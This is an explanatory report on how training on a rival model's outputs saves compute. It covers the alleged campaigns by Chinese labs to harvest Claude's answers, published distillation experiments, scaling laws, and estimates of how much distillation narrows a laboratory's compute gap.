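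Most of the resulting examples go into SFT, but some can go into mid-training, a short continuation of pre-training on carefully selected text. Olmo 3's developers published their whole process, which shows how the stages fit together. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training the 32-billion-parameter version on about 5.5 trillion tokens, mid-training it on 100-billion-token mixes that included reasoning traces, and then extending the length of text it could handle. SFT, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and RL followed. Mid-training can therefore use several times more purchased text than SFT. In RL, the student must generate its own attempts, but a rival's model can still help with the tasks and the scoring.

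### What each use replaces

Worked answers and reasoning traces give a model a starting point for RL, which can only reward success if the model sometimes succeeds. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. When they applied RL directly to Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model, its average score on three agent benchmarks rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. When they instead began by fine-tuning the model on recordings of Z.ai's GLM-4.7 performing tasks, it scored 15.1%, and RL then raised this to 21.7%. The recordings replaced demonstrations by human programmers and a great deal of computing that a weak model would have spent on failed attempts.

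A stronger model may need less help. DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying RL to its V3 base model without any worked examples, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek began training R1 with a few thousand examples. For a developer with a good base model, purchased traces may save more work on style and consistency than on basic reasoning. They probably save more on long agent tasks, where models succeed less often early in training.

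A rival's model can also act as the grader in RL. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not whether an explanation is helpful. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against rubrics (lists of criteria), and in September that Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude as a judge. DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how such judgements become rewards, though the judge there was DeepSeek's own V3. V3 compared two responses to the same request four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. It used 66,000 of these pairs to train a reward model, which could score new responses without further calls to V3. Using a rival's model instead of V3 would save a developer from paying human raters or running a large judge on its own chips.

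RL also needs many tasks. An RL environment combines a task with the software a model needs to attempt it and an automatic check of the result. In its February report, Anthropic wrote that distillers sometimes wanted Claude to generate the tens of thousands of unique tasks that RL requires. In September it alleged that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Alibaba used it to help develop RL environments. Xiaomi allegedly had Claude reconstruct developers' working environments from transcripts of their sessions. Using Claude this way mainly saves programmers' time. A task can also be reused many times. For example, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at a question each time it came up in training. But tasks vary widely in value. When Raoof and colleagues ran the same RL procedure on eight sources of tasks, the resulting models' average scores differed by up to 7.6 points.

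One alleged Zhipu project combined several of these uses. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking challenges and had another American company's top model solve them. They then used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions.

Cleaning existing data may be the most common use. Interconnects describes most distillation as running many tokens through a model to produce a few good ones for training. Over ten days in June, Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through Zhipu's system for cleaning reasoning traces. Xiaomi allegedly had Claude turn long conversations into tidier exchanges. Like other work on synthetic data, this cleaning replaces computing power directly. But many models can clean data, so it probably transfers less of what is special about Claude than worked answers do.

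A laboratory's engineers can also use a rival's model as a coding assistant. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to build internal infrastructure and advance research on model architecture. This is not distillation in the strict sense, because the engineers don't train a model on the outputs. It saves them time, and it might also save computing power if they write more efficient training code, but Anthropic gives no evidence about how often that happened.

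### How much text the campaigns could have produced

A useful distillation dataset can be small. DeepSeek released several small models trained on R1's outputs, and its paper reports a dataset of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI states in a footnote that these models were trained on R1's full output probabilities, but Guha and colleagues describe the method as supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning and answers. If Guha and colleagues are right, the training needed only the kind of text that an API can return.

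Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, made the best-known estimate of how much data the February campaigns could have produced. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together. He judged that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the stages that follow pre-training and mid-training. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens at 10,000 tokens per exchange.

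| Text | Tokens | How the figure is reached |
|---|---|---|
| SFT for DeepSeek's distilled models | 4.3 billion | 804,745 examples of 5,355 tokens |
| SFT for Olmo 3 | 20 billion | Lambert's figure |
| Mid-training mix for Olmo 3 | 100 billion | Developers' figure |
| MiniMax and Moonshot, February 2026 | 150–400 billion | 16.4 million exchanges of 10,000–25,000 tokens |
| Alibaba, September 2026 | 1.5 trillion | 151 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens |
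| Pre-training of Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | 5.5 trillion | Developers' figure |

The Alibaba figure is a poor guide to the amount of useful training data, even though it looks large enough to pre-train a model. In a coding session, the software normally resends the whole conversation with every request, including instructions, files and earlier results, so an exchange can contain thousands of tokens that the developer already has.

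Suppose a session opens with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and runs for 20 requests. After each request, Claude writes 500 tokens and the computer returns another 500, such as the results of a test. The 20 requests and their responses contain 400,000 tokens in total, an average of 20,000 each, which is within Lambert's range. Most of these tokens are repeats, because each request resends the session so far. The complete session has only about 30,000 distinct tokens, and Claude wrote 10,000 of them. Developers usually train the student to reproduce only the teacher's words, so the student would learn to imitate just 2.5% of the 400,000 tokens.

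If all of Alibaba's exchanges looked like this, Claude would have written about 75 billion tokens, which matches the earlier estimate based on 500 usable tokens per exchange. If every exchange were a separate problem with an answer as long as the average R1 example, the total would be about 800 billion. Anthropic describes both reasoning traces and long software tasks as targets, so the true amount could lie anywhere between these figures. It could also be lower, because some requests fail, some answers are duplicates, and a developer that uses Claude to clean its traces generates a second exchange for the same reasoning.

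Even the lower figure is far more than researchers have tested in public. At 20 requests per session, 151 million exchanges would be about 7.5 million sessions. The largest dataset that Raoof and colleagues built had 100,000, and they caution that nobody has tested whether their results hold for millions. Scores did not clearly improve when they went from 31,600 to 100,000 sessions by recording more attempts at the same tasks, but kept rising when they had a model rewrite some of the tasks to make them more varied.

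### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

Raoof and colleagues compared five models as teachers by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on each one's recorded outputs from the same set of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, was the best of the five at the benchmark tasks but produced the worst student, which averaged 11.9%. The students of GLM-4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 averaged 18.2% and 18.6%. Qwen3-8B scored 2.7% without fine-tuning, so training on GPT-5.3-Codex's outputs still helped, but less than training on the outputs of weaker teachers.

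OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, which may explain this result, though the experiment did not test that. A student model would then be trained on GPT-5.3-Codex's actions without most of the reasoning behind them, while GLM's and Kimi's outputs include their reasoning. That would help explain why the alleged campaigns put so much effort into obtaining reasoning traces.

Hidden reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because Guha and colleagues found a similar result with two models that show their reasoning. Student models trained on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored about 2 to 3 points higher on average than those trained on R1's, although R1 itself was stronger on several of the tests. On one set of science and maths problems, R1 led QwQ by 23 points.

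The student's ability to imitate the teacher also matters. A small model can copy the form of a long argument without being able to carry out each step. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learn better from short, simple reasoning than from a strong teacher's long traces. Among teachers, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models tend to reason concisely while R1 goes into more detail, according to *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026).

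Despite these results, stronger teachers can still be better. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) found that training on reasoning traces often left students worse than before, but when one teacher was much stronger than another, the stronger one tended to be the better choice. Most students in these experiments were also small. The companies accused of distilling Claude train much larger models, which can probably imitate a frontier model more easily.

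A developer still needs computing power to find out which outputs suit its own model. Each of Raoof and colleagues' small fine-tuning tests used 160 hours of chip time, so 100 of them would use 16,000 hours, and tests on a larger student would take more. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes retraining the teacher so that a particular student can follow its reasoning more easily. A company distilling its own model can do this, but an API customer cannot retrain Claude and can only change its prompts, select among the answers, or have another model rewrite them.

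### DeepSeek's use after February

Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on V4, its next major model. He thought a small team had probably collected them while running experiments. If the exchanges were all worked answers, they would amount to less than a fifth of the set that DeepSeek used to train its own distilled models. If they were used to grade attempts during a live RL run, 150,000 grades would cover about 3% of a run the size of R1-Zero's, which involved about 5.3 million attempts.

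The 150,000 exchanges could have mattered more for training a reward model. At four judgements per pair, they would be enough for 37,500 pairs, over half the number DeepSeek used for R1's helpfulness reward. But Anthropic listed grading as only one of three purposes, so the real number of pairs would have been smaller.

The later figures do not contradict Lambert's prediction about V4, because DeepSeek had released that model by June, when Raoof and colleagues discussed it, and Anthropic's larger count covers 14 days in July. But that count, 12.1 million exchanges, is about 80 times the February figure. At 500 usable tokens per exchange, it would come to 6 billion tokens, more than the dataset behind DeepSeek's distilled models. That many exchanges would also be enough to grade every attempt in two training runs the size of R1-Zero's.

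It is therefore no longer safe to call DeepSeek's use of Claude "negligible". Some of the 12.1 million exchanges were customers' requests that DeepSeek allegedly passed on to Claude, and Anthropic does not say how many of the answers DeepSeek kept. That many exchanges could have substantially improved a later model, but there is no public evidence yet that they did.

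## How much compute does distillation save in controlled experiments?

In published experiments, distillation cuts the compute needed to reach a given score by anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of 100. The largest savings come from narrow tests, such as competition maths, or from methods that use the teacher's probabilities, which API customers don't get. When a student learns from text alone, the first thousand examples save a lot of compute and later ones save much less.

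### Measuring the saving

Researchers measure the compute-saving factor at a chosen score, dividing the compute a model needs to reach it without distillation by the compute it needs with distillation. The answer can change enormously with the test. Suppose a developer trains a distilled model with 10²³ FLOP, and it scores 80% in maths and 50% in science. The developer then trains undistilled models with increasing amounts of compute:

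| Training compute (FLOP) | Maths | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 3 × 10²³ | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| 10²⁴ | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| 10²⁵ | 80% | 70% | 75% |

How much compute distillation saves for a single model depends on what is tested. Matching the distilled model in maths without distillation takes 10²⁵ FLOP, 100 times the compute the distilled model used. Matching it in science takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 times as much, and matching its average score of 65% takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10 times as much.

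The factor also depends on the alternative to distillation. Without a teacher, the developer could pre-train a larger model or run more RL, and the fair comparison is with whichever needs less compute. A company that trains a teacher only to distil it has to count all of the teacher's training compute, whereas an API customer does not.

Some experiments don't show how many times less compute distillation needs. Raoof and colleagues, for example, found that training on another model's recordings helped Qwen3-8B far more on agent tasks than RL alone, but nobody knows how much RL the undistilled model would have needed to catch up, or whether it ever would. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because many of the alleged distillation campaigns targeted coding and tool use.

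### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence comes from the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Guha and colleagues describe this as training on text, while a footnote from Epoch AI says it used the teacher's full probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* supports the first description. It reports ordinary fine-tuning of each student, for two to three passes over the 804,745 written examples, and does not mention the teacher's probabilities. An API customer could therefore do the same, as long as the provider shows the model's full reasoning.

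The fine-tuning itself took only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student, estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token. Pre-training a model of similar size on 10 trillion tokens takes about 900 times as much compute.

The table below shows the students' scores, which Epoch AI collected, alongside DeepSeek's measurements of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. AIME is an American high-school maths competition, MATH is a set of generally easier competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

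| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

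The smallest student beats GPT-4o on both maths tests, scoring three times as high on AIME. On GPQA, which has four-option questions, it scores 16 points below GPT-4o and only about 9 points above random guessing. The smallest student that beats GPT-4o on GPQA has 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a few billion tokens can teach a model to work through a problem step by step, but it probably adds few facts, and a small model can store fewer of them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's distilled "mini" models also tend to do worse on tests of knowledge.

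Epoch AI infers that R1's students needed several times less pre-training compute for their GPQA scores, and multiple orders of magnitude less for their MATH scores. It finds the difference suspicious and warns against relying on particular benchmarks. The MATH figure in particular is open to doubt. The 32-billion-parameter student scores only 1.5 points higher than the 7-billion-parameter one. When a score barely rises with size, matching it by scaling alone takes a huge amount of compute, and a small difference in score dramatically changes the estimated saving. DeepSeek also built the two smallest students on Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and the larger ones on general models. This probably raised the small students' maths scores above what distillation alone would have achieved.

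Comparing the students with ordinary chat models also counts all the gains from reasoning at length as gains from distillation. A developer without a teacher could get some of those gains from RL, using a fraction of the compute that a much larger pre-training run would need.

Savings look smaller across a broad range of tests. Epoch AI points to Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, and so roughly a sixth of the pre-training compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's development, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Its other example is OpenAI's mini models, which, judging by their speed, probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing the two preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, a smaller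 model does not need proportionally less training compute if its developer trains it on more text. Neither example is a controlled experiment, and Epoch AI calls the evidence weak, but both are consistent with its estimate of a several-fold saving for broad abilities.

### A thousand examples against reinforcement learning

For a developer that wants a reasoning model, RL is a more realistic alternative to distillation than a larger pre-training run. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares the two methods on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on only 920 of R1's written answers and compared it with three models trained from the same base by RL without a teacher.

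| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before further training | None | 16.8% | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| SimpleRL | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 48.4% |
| ORZ | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% |
| DAPO | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 48.7% |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

The difference in compute is probably larger than the difference in examples, because an RL run makes many attempts at each question. But the 920 questions were past AIME problems, so the distilled model practised on the kind of question that appears on AIME. On GPQA, a different kind of test, its lead over ORZ is only 2.3 points. The RL models' scores on AIME 2024 also range from 27.3% to 50.6%, which shows how much performance depends on running RL well. A developer with a better RL method would save less compute by distilling.

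DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student started from the same base model, so comparing the two suggests what more data adds. DeepSeek's student learned from 875 times as many examples and scored 11 points higher on AIME 2024 and 2 points higher on GPQA. The comparison is inexact because many of DeepSeek's examples covered other subjects and the two teams tested their models separately. Even so, most of the improvement over the base model seems to come from a very small number of examples.

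*s1* (2025) also used a tiny dataset, narrowing 59,000 samples to 1,000. According to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), the 1,000 questions came with reasoning traces from a Google model, and fine-tuning on them produced strong reasoning. This is again distillation from text. *s1* also showed that its model scored higher when allowed to reason for longer. *It's Not That Simple* attributes that pattern mainly to the way *s1* cut some answers short, and finds that undistilled models can show it too, so the pattern is not evidence of anything the model learned from its teacher.

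A small number of examples can be enough because the base model already has much of the necessary ability. Most of the compute in RL goes to trying many approaches to find those that work. A distilled student skips this search and copies the approach that the teacher ended up with. DeepSeek, for example, used 101,000 hours of chip time to train R1-Zero and 41,000 more to train R1, but only 5,000 to create its fine-tuning datasets. An outsider who distils R1 needs something like the 5,000 hours and avoids the other 142,000, though the resulting student is weaker than R1.

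### What the teacher's probabilities add

A student that learns only from a teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it slips early in a long answer, it can end up in a situation that the teacher's text never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own answers. The teacher reads each answer, and the student learns from the difference between the probabilities the two models assigned to every token. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from an American AI company, the penalty for a token x is

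log p(x | student) − log p(x | teacher).

In the earlier example, "Fever, cough and aching muscles suggest", the teacher gives "fracture" a probability of 0.0001. If the student writes "fracture" after giving it a probability of 0.01, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. If the student writes "pneumonia" and gives it 0.30, as the teacher does, the penalty is zero. On-policy distillation scores every token separately in this way, while RL typically gives one score for the whole answer, which doesn't show which step went wrong.

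The method needs only the teacher's probability for each token that the student wrote, not for every possible token. But providers generally don't let API customers submit a student's text and get back their best models' probabilities for it.

Alibaba's experiments with its own models show how much this can save. Its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training small models from larger ones at about a tenth of the chip time that its full post-training process would need. The recipe has two phases, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also uses for models that handle images. The student first learns from the teachers' written responses, then writes its own while training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's. For an 8-billion-parameter student, Alibaba tried both RL and on-policy distillation after the first phase:

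| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' text only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Text, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Text, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation took a tenth of the time and gave better scores, so the saving at equal scores would be more than tenfold. But both versions had already learned from the teachers' text, so the comparison measures what the teachers' probabilities add after text distillation, not how much text distillation itself saved.

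Thinking Machines Lab repeated the comparison and also measured the effect of buying more text. It used Tinker, its own training service, so it has a commercial interest in the method. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 of another model's written answers, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. They then compared three ways of raising the score to about 70%:

- **More text.** Continuing the same fine-tuning would take about 1.6 million more examples, by extrapolation from the trend so far. The student's training would use 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and generating the text would use another 3.4 × 10²¹.
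- **RL.** Alibaba's RL run reached 67.6%, and Thinking Machines Lab estimates that it cost about as much as training on the extra text.
- **On-policy distillation.** It took 77,000 prompts and about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including the teacher's share. That is 9 times less than training on the extra text if the text already exists, and about 30 times less if someone has to generate it.

A second experiment isolated the compute that RL uses for search. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 training steps, while RL had needed 70. Shorter answers and smaller batches saved more, and the lab puts the total reduction in compute at 50 to 100 times, excluding the RL run that produced the teacher. Copying a skill therefore took much less compute than discovering it, but this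 method requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

### Savings for a developer that sees only text

| Experiment | What the student received | Alternative | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's students on GPQA, as read by Epoch AI | Text | More pre-training | Several-fold |
| R1's students on MATH, as read by Epoch AI | Text | More pre-training | Orders of magnitude |
| 920 answers from R1 | Text | RL | Large, and with higher scores |
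| Thinking Machines Lab, from 60% to 70% on AIME | Text | RL | About none |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Text, then probabilities | RL after text | Over tenfold |
| Thinking Machines Lab, from 60% to 70% on AIME | Text, then probabilities | More text | 9 to 30 times |
| Thinking Machines Lab, copying an RL-trained model | Probabilities | RL | 50 to 100 times |

Only the first four rows apply to a developer that buys Claude's answers. Among these, training on text saved a great deal of compute compared with RL in one experiment and almost none in another, probably because the two experiments measured different stages of training. The student with 920 examples was learning to reason at length for the first time, while Thinking Machines Lab's student had already learned from 400,000 examples.

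Thinking Machines Lab found that, after the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the student's score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. On that trend, the student needs 400,000 examples to score 60% and 2 million to score 70%, and it would need 10 million to score 80%. At some point a developer does better to run its own RL. Training on a teacher's text probably saves the most compute when the developer starts on a new skill.

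A better teacher can delay that point. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on outputs from a later version of R1 reached 86% on AIME 2024, though Thinking Machines Lab notes that the number of prompts is not public. Buying text can also help a developer short of chips, even when it saves no compute overall, because the provider's chips generate the text. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that generating the extra 1.6 million answers takes more than twice as much compute as training on them.

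Developers can also combine text and probabilities. Alibaba, Xiaomi and Z.ai have all adopted on-policy distillation to train their own models. A company could use a rival's text to improve its largest model, then use the full probabilities from that improved model to train its smaller ones. The second step would need no further access to the rival's model.

### Counting the teacher's cost

All the savings above exclude the compute used to train the teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when distillation still saves compute if the teacher's training is included. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. Their experiments covered pre-training, and the students learned from the teacher's full output probabilities.

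They measured each model by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. In ordinary training, the loss follows the formula

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers estimate A, B, α, β and γ, all positive, from many training runs. A larger model shrinks the first fraction and more data shrinks the second, with diminishing returns in both cases.

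For a distilled student, the loss is a function of three quantities:

Lₛ = Lₛ(Nₛ, Dₛ, Lₜ), where Lₜ = L(Nₜ, Dₜ).

Nₛ is the number of parameters in the student, Dₛ is the number of tokens it learns from, and Lₜ is the teacher's loss. The teacher's size Nₜ and training data Dₜ affect the student only through Lₜ, so a small teacher trained on a lot of text is as useful as a large one trained on less if their losses are equal.

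With enough data and compute, ordinary training produces a student at least as good as distillation does. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's compute or data is below a threshold that rises with the student's size.

To illustrate the second condition, suppose ordinary training takes 10 units of compute to reach a certain loss, and distillation takes 5, including the compute used to run the teacher. If the teacher already exists, distillation halves the compute needed. If the developer has to spend 20 units training a teacher for one student, the total rises to 25, compared with 10 for ordinary training. The two methods break even at four students, when each takes 40 units in total.

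An API customer meets the second condition because the provider has already trained the teacher for its own business. A developer with little compute is also more likely to be below the threshold. But the experiments gave students the teacher's probabilities for every token of a pre-training run, which API customers can't obtain. The results therefore help to predict when distillation saves compute, but not how much a developer would save by fine-tuning on purchased text.

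### Why a better teacher does not always save more

Busbridge and colleagues also found that improving the teacher eventually made the student worse, an effect called the capacity gap. As the teacher improved, students matched its probabilities less closely, and past a certain point this mismatch outweighed the benefit of the teacher's better predictions. The capacity gap may be one reason Guha and colleagues and Raoof and colleagues got weaker students from some stronger teachers.

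An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposed that each student size has one best teacher size, which small experiments could predict. Busbridge and colleagues argue that the gap depends on how much better the teacher can learn than the student, not just on size, so training a teacher for longer can widen the gap, as can making the teacher larger.

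The same problem can arise with on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab planned to use Qwen3-32B as its teacher but switched to Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better for a student of the same size. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for the method to succeed, which a higher-scoring teacher may not meet. The teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student has not already encountered in training.

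A compute-saving factor therefore applies only to a particular pair of teacher and student models. A company with a small model may save no more compute by distilling the newest Claude than by distilling an older or cheaper one. If the teacher's text must also demonstrate abilities that are new to the student, each new batch of Claude's answers will save a company less compute, whatever the size of its model, unless Claude has improved.

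## How much compute does distillation save a whole laboratory?

Distillation probably cuts the compute that a trailing laboratory needs by a factor of two to four, though the evidence is limited. Some maths experiments showed hundredfold savings, but each covered only one skill of one model. A laboratory also needs compute for skills that distillation helps less, for failed experiments, and for pre-training, where using a rival's answers saves very little.

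### From one benchmark to a whole budget

A laboratory normally builds one general model, not a separate model for each skill, so the skill that distillation helps least limits the total saving in compute. Suppose distillation cuts the compute needed for the model's maths ability a hundredfold and for its scientific knowledge threefold. The laboratory cannot make its pre-training run a hundred times smaller, because the model would then know too little science.

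Final training runs are also a small part of a laboratory's R&D compute budget. By Denain and Wu's estimates, given earlier, they took about 10% of it at OpenAI and less than a quarter at MiniMax and Z.ai. If OpenAI's final runs had cost nothing, it would still have needed about 90% of that budget.

A simple formula gives the saving for the whole laboratory. Let wᵢ be the share of R&D compute that stage i would take without distillation, and sᵢ the factor by which distillation reduces that stage. The laboratory's compute-saving factor is

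S = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + w₃/s₃).

For example, suppose distillation halves the compute for experiments, cuts compute for post-training to a quarter and leaves pre-training unchanged. All the shares and reductions below are assumptions. The 80% share for experiments is in line with the three companies' spending, but the even split between pre-training and post-training is a guess.

| Stage | Assumed share without distillation | Assumed reduction | Compute left |
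|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models | 80 | 2 times | 40 |
| Pre-training of released models | 10 | None | 10 |
| Post-training of released models | 10 | 4 times | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 1.9 times | 52.5 |

Distillation cuts the laboratory's total compute by a factor of 1.9, and nearly all of that saving comes from experiments. The factor would be 1.08 if distillation left the compute for experiments unchanged, and 3.1 if it cut that compute fourfold. If post-training took no compute, the factor would rise only to 2. A claim that distillation cuts a laboratory's compute several times over therefore depends mostly on its effect on experiments, where the evidence is weakest.

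The shares of compute are also shifting in distillation's favour. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning (RL), up from a twentieth in early 2024. If distillation cut RL-related compute fourfold and nothing else, it would have reduced a laboratory's total compute by a factor of 1.04 when RL took a twentieth of it, and would reduce it by a factor of 1.6 at half. The cut in RL-related compute may be less than fourfold, because a student model still has to generate its own attempts during RL.

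Pre-training might also take less compute, if good examples let a smaller model do the work of a larger one. Experiments could then take less too, because laboratories run many of them on scaled-down versions of the model they plan to build. If compute fell threefold at every stage, the laboratory's total would fall threefold. But an outsider cannot copy the forms of distillation that help most with pre-training. Meta, for example, trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one, so that the smaller models learned from the larger one on as much text as it was trained on. Epoch AI thinks this would be much harder with only outside access to a rival's model.

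We cannot tell from the companies' accounts which of these cases is closest to the truth. If distillation cut spending on experiments and final runs by the same proportion, final runs would take the same share as before. In dollars, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final runs, some 40 times the roughly $109 million MiniMax spent. Distillation could explain part of that gap, but MiniMax was also building weaker models and could read other companies' research. The accounts also end too early to show the effect of the largest alleged campaigns. Z.ai's figures end in June 2025 and MiniMax's in September 2025, while Anthropic dates most of the traffic in its later report to the middle of 2026.

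### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI made the best-known estimate for a whole laboratory. It asked whether a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute could make up the difference by using its compute more efficiently, and considered three ways to do so.

A laboratory short of compute has a reason to try to invent better algorithms, but richer rivals can test more ideas and hire more of the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Many of the most important inventions, including reasoning models, also came from companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason to expect poorer laboratories to innovate faster.

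Copying rivals' ideas takes fewer resources than inventing new ones, but richer laboratories can copy too, especially when competitors publish their models. Copying also takes time. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

That leaves distillation, which helps poorer laboratories more than richer ones. Because savings on single benchmarks varied so much, Epoch AI looked for distilled models that kept about 95% of the original model's performance across many subjects. It relied on the two examples in the previous section: Olmo 3's sixfold saving in training tokens, which is an upper limit, and OpenAI's mini models.

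From this, Epoch AI concluded that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several. It would "weakly guess" that this narrows a tenfold gap by that factor without closing it. If "several" means three to five, the gap would shrink to roughly two to three times.

Epoch AI itself calls this evidence "patchy" and "shoddy". Distillation saves training data in one example and parameters in the other, and it is unclear how either saving converts into compute. Epoch AI would also be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

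The sixfold figure for Olmo 3 also leaves out the millions of hours of chip time that its developers spent on synthetic data. OpenAI owned the teachers for its mini models, so it could use their full probabilities, which a rival cannot get. Both examples concern single models, so neither shows that a laboratory can run fewer experiments. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spent much more on experiments than on final runs, and takes this as a sign that borrowed ideas had not removed the need for experiments.

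The Washington think tank IFP reached a similar result by a different method, described in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, or half.

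Halving the lead in months cuts the compute gap by much more than half. If each month of lead requires multiplying compute by the same amount, a 13-month lead corresponds to 16 times the compute and a 6.5-month lead to the square root of that, or 4 times. IFP's estimate therefore implies that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of about four, in line with Epoch AI's "several". The two estimates are not fully independent, because both relied partly on the small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, similarly thinks that the gap could almost double without distillation.

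Some claims are about money rather than compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* puts DeepSeek's R&D savings from using other companies' models at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. For comparison, Z.ai spent about $216 million on R&D compute in a year. If a company with that budget had avoided another $200 million of computing, its compute-saving factor would be about 2, and if it had avoided $1 billion, the factor would be nearly 6. But R&D costs also include salaries and data, so compute could be a very small part of DeepSeek's savings.

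### The compute in the harvested text

Producing the harvested text took surprisingly little computing. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, so suppose Claude has 100 billion active parameters. If Alibaba's alleged exchanges contained 1.5 trillion tokens, as estimated earlier, processing them took

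2 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is 0.06% of a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. If Claude were ten times larger than assumed, the figure would be only 0.6%.

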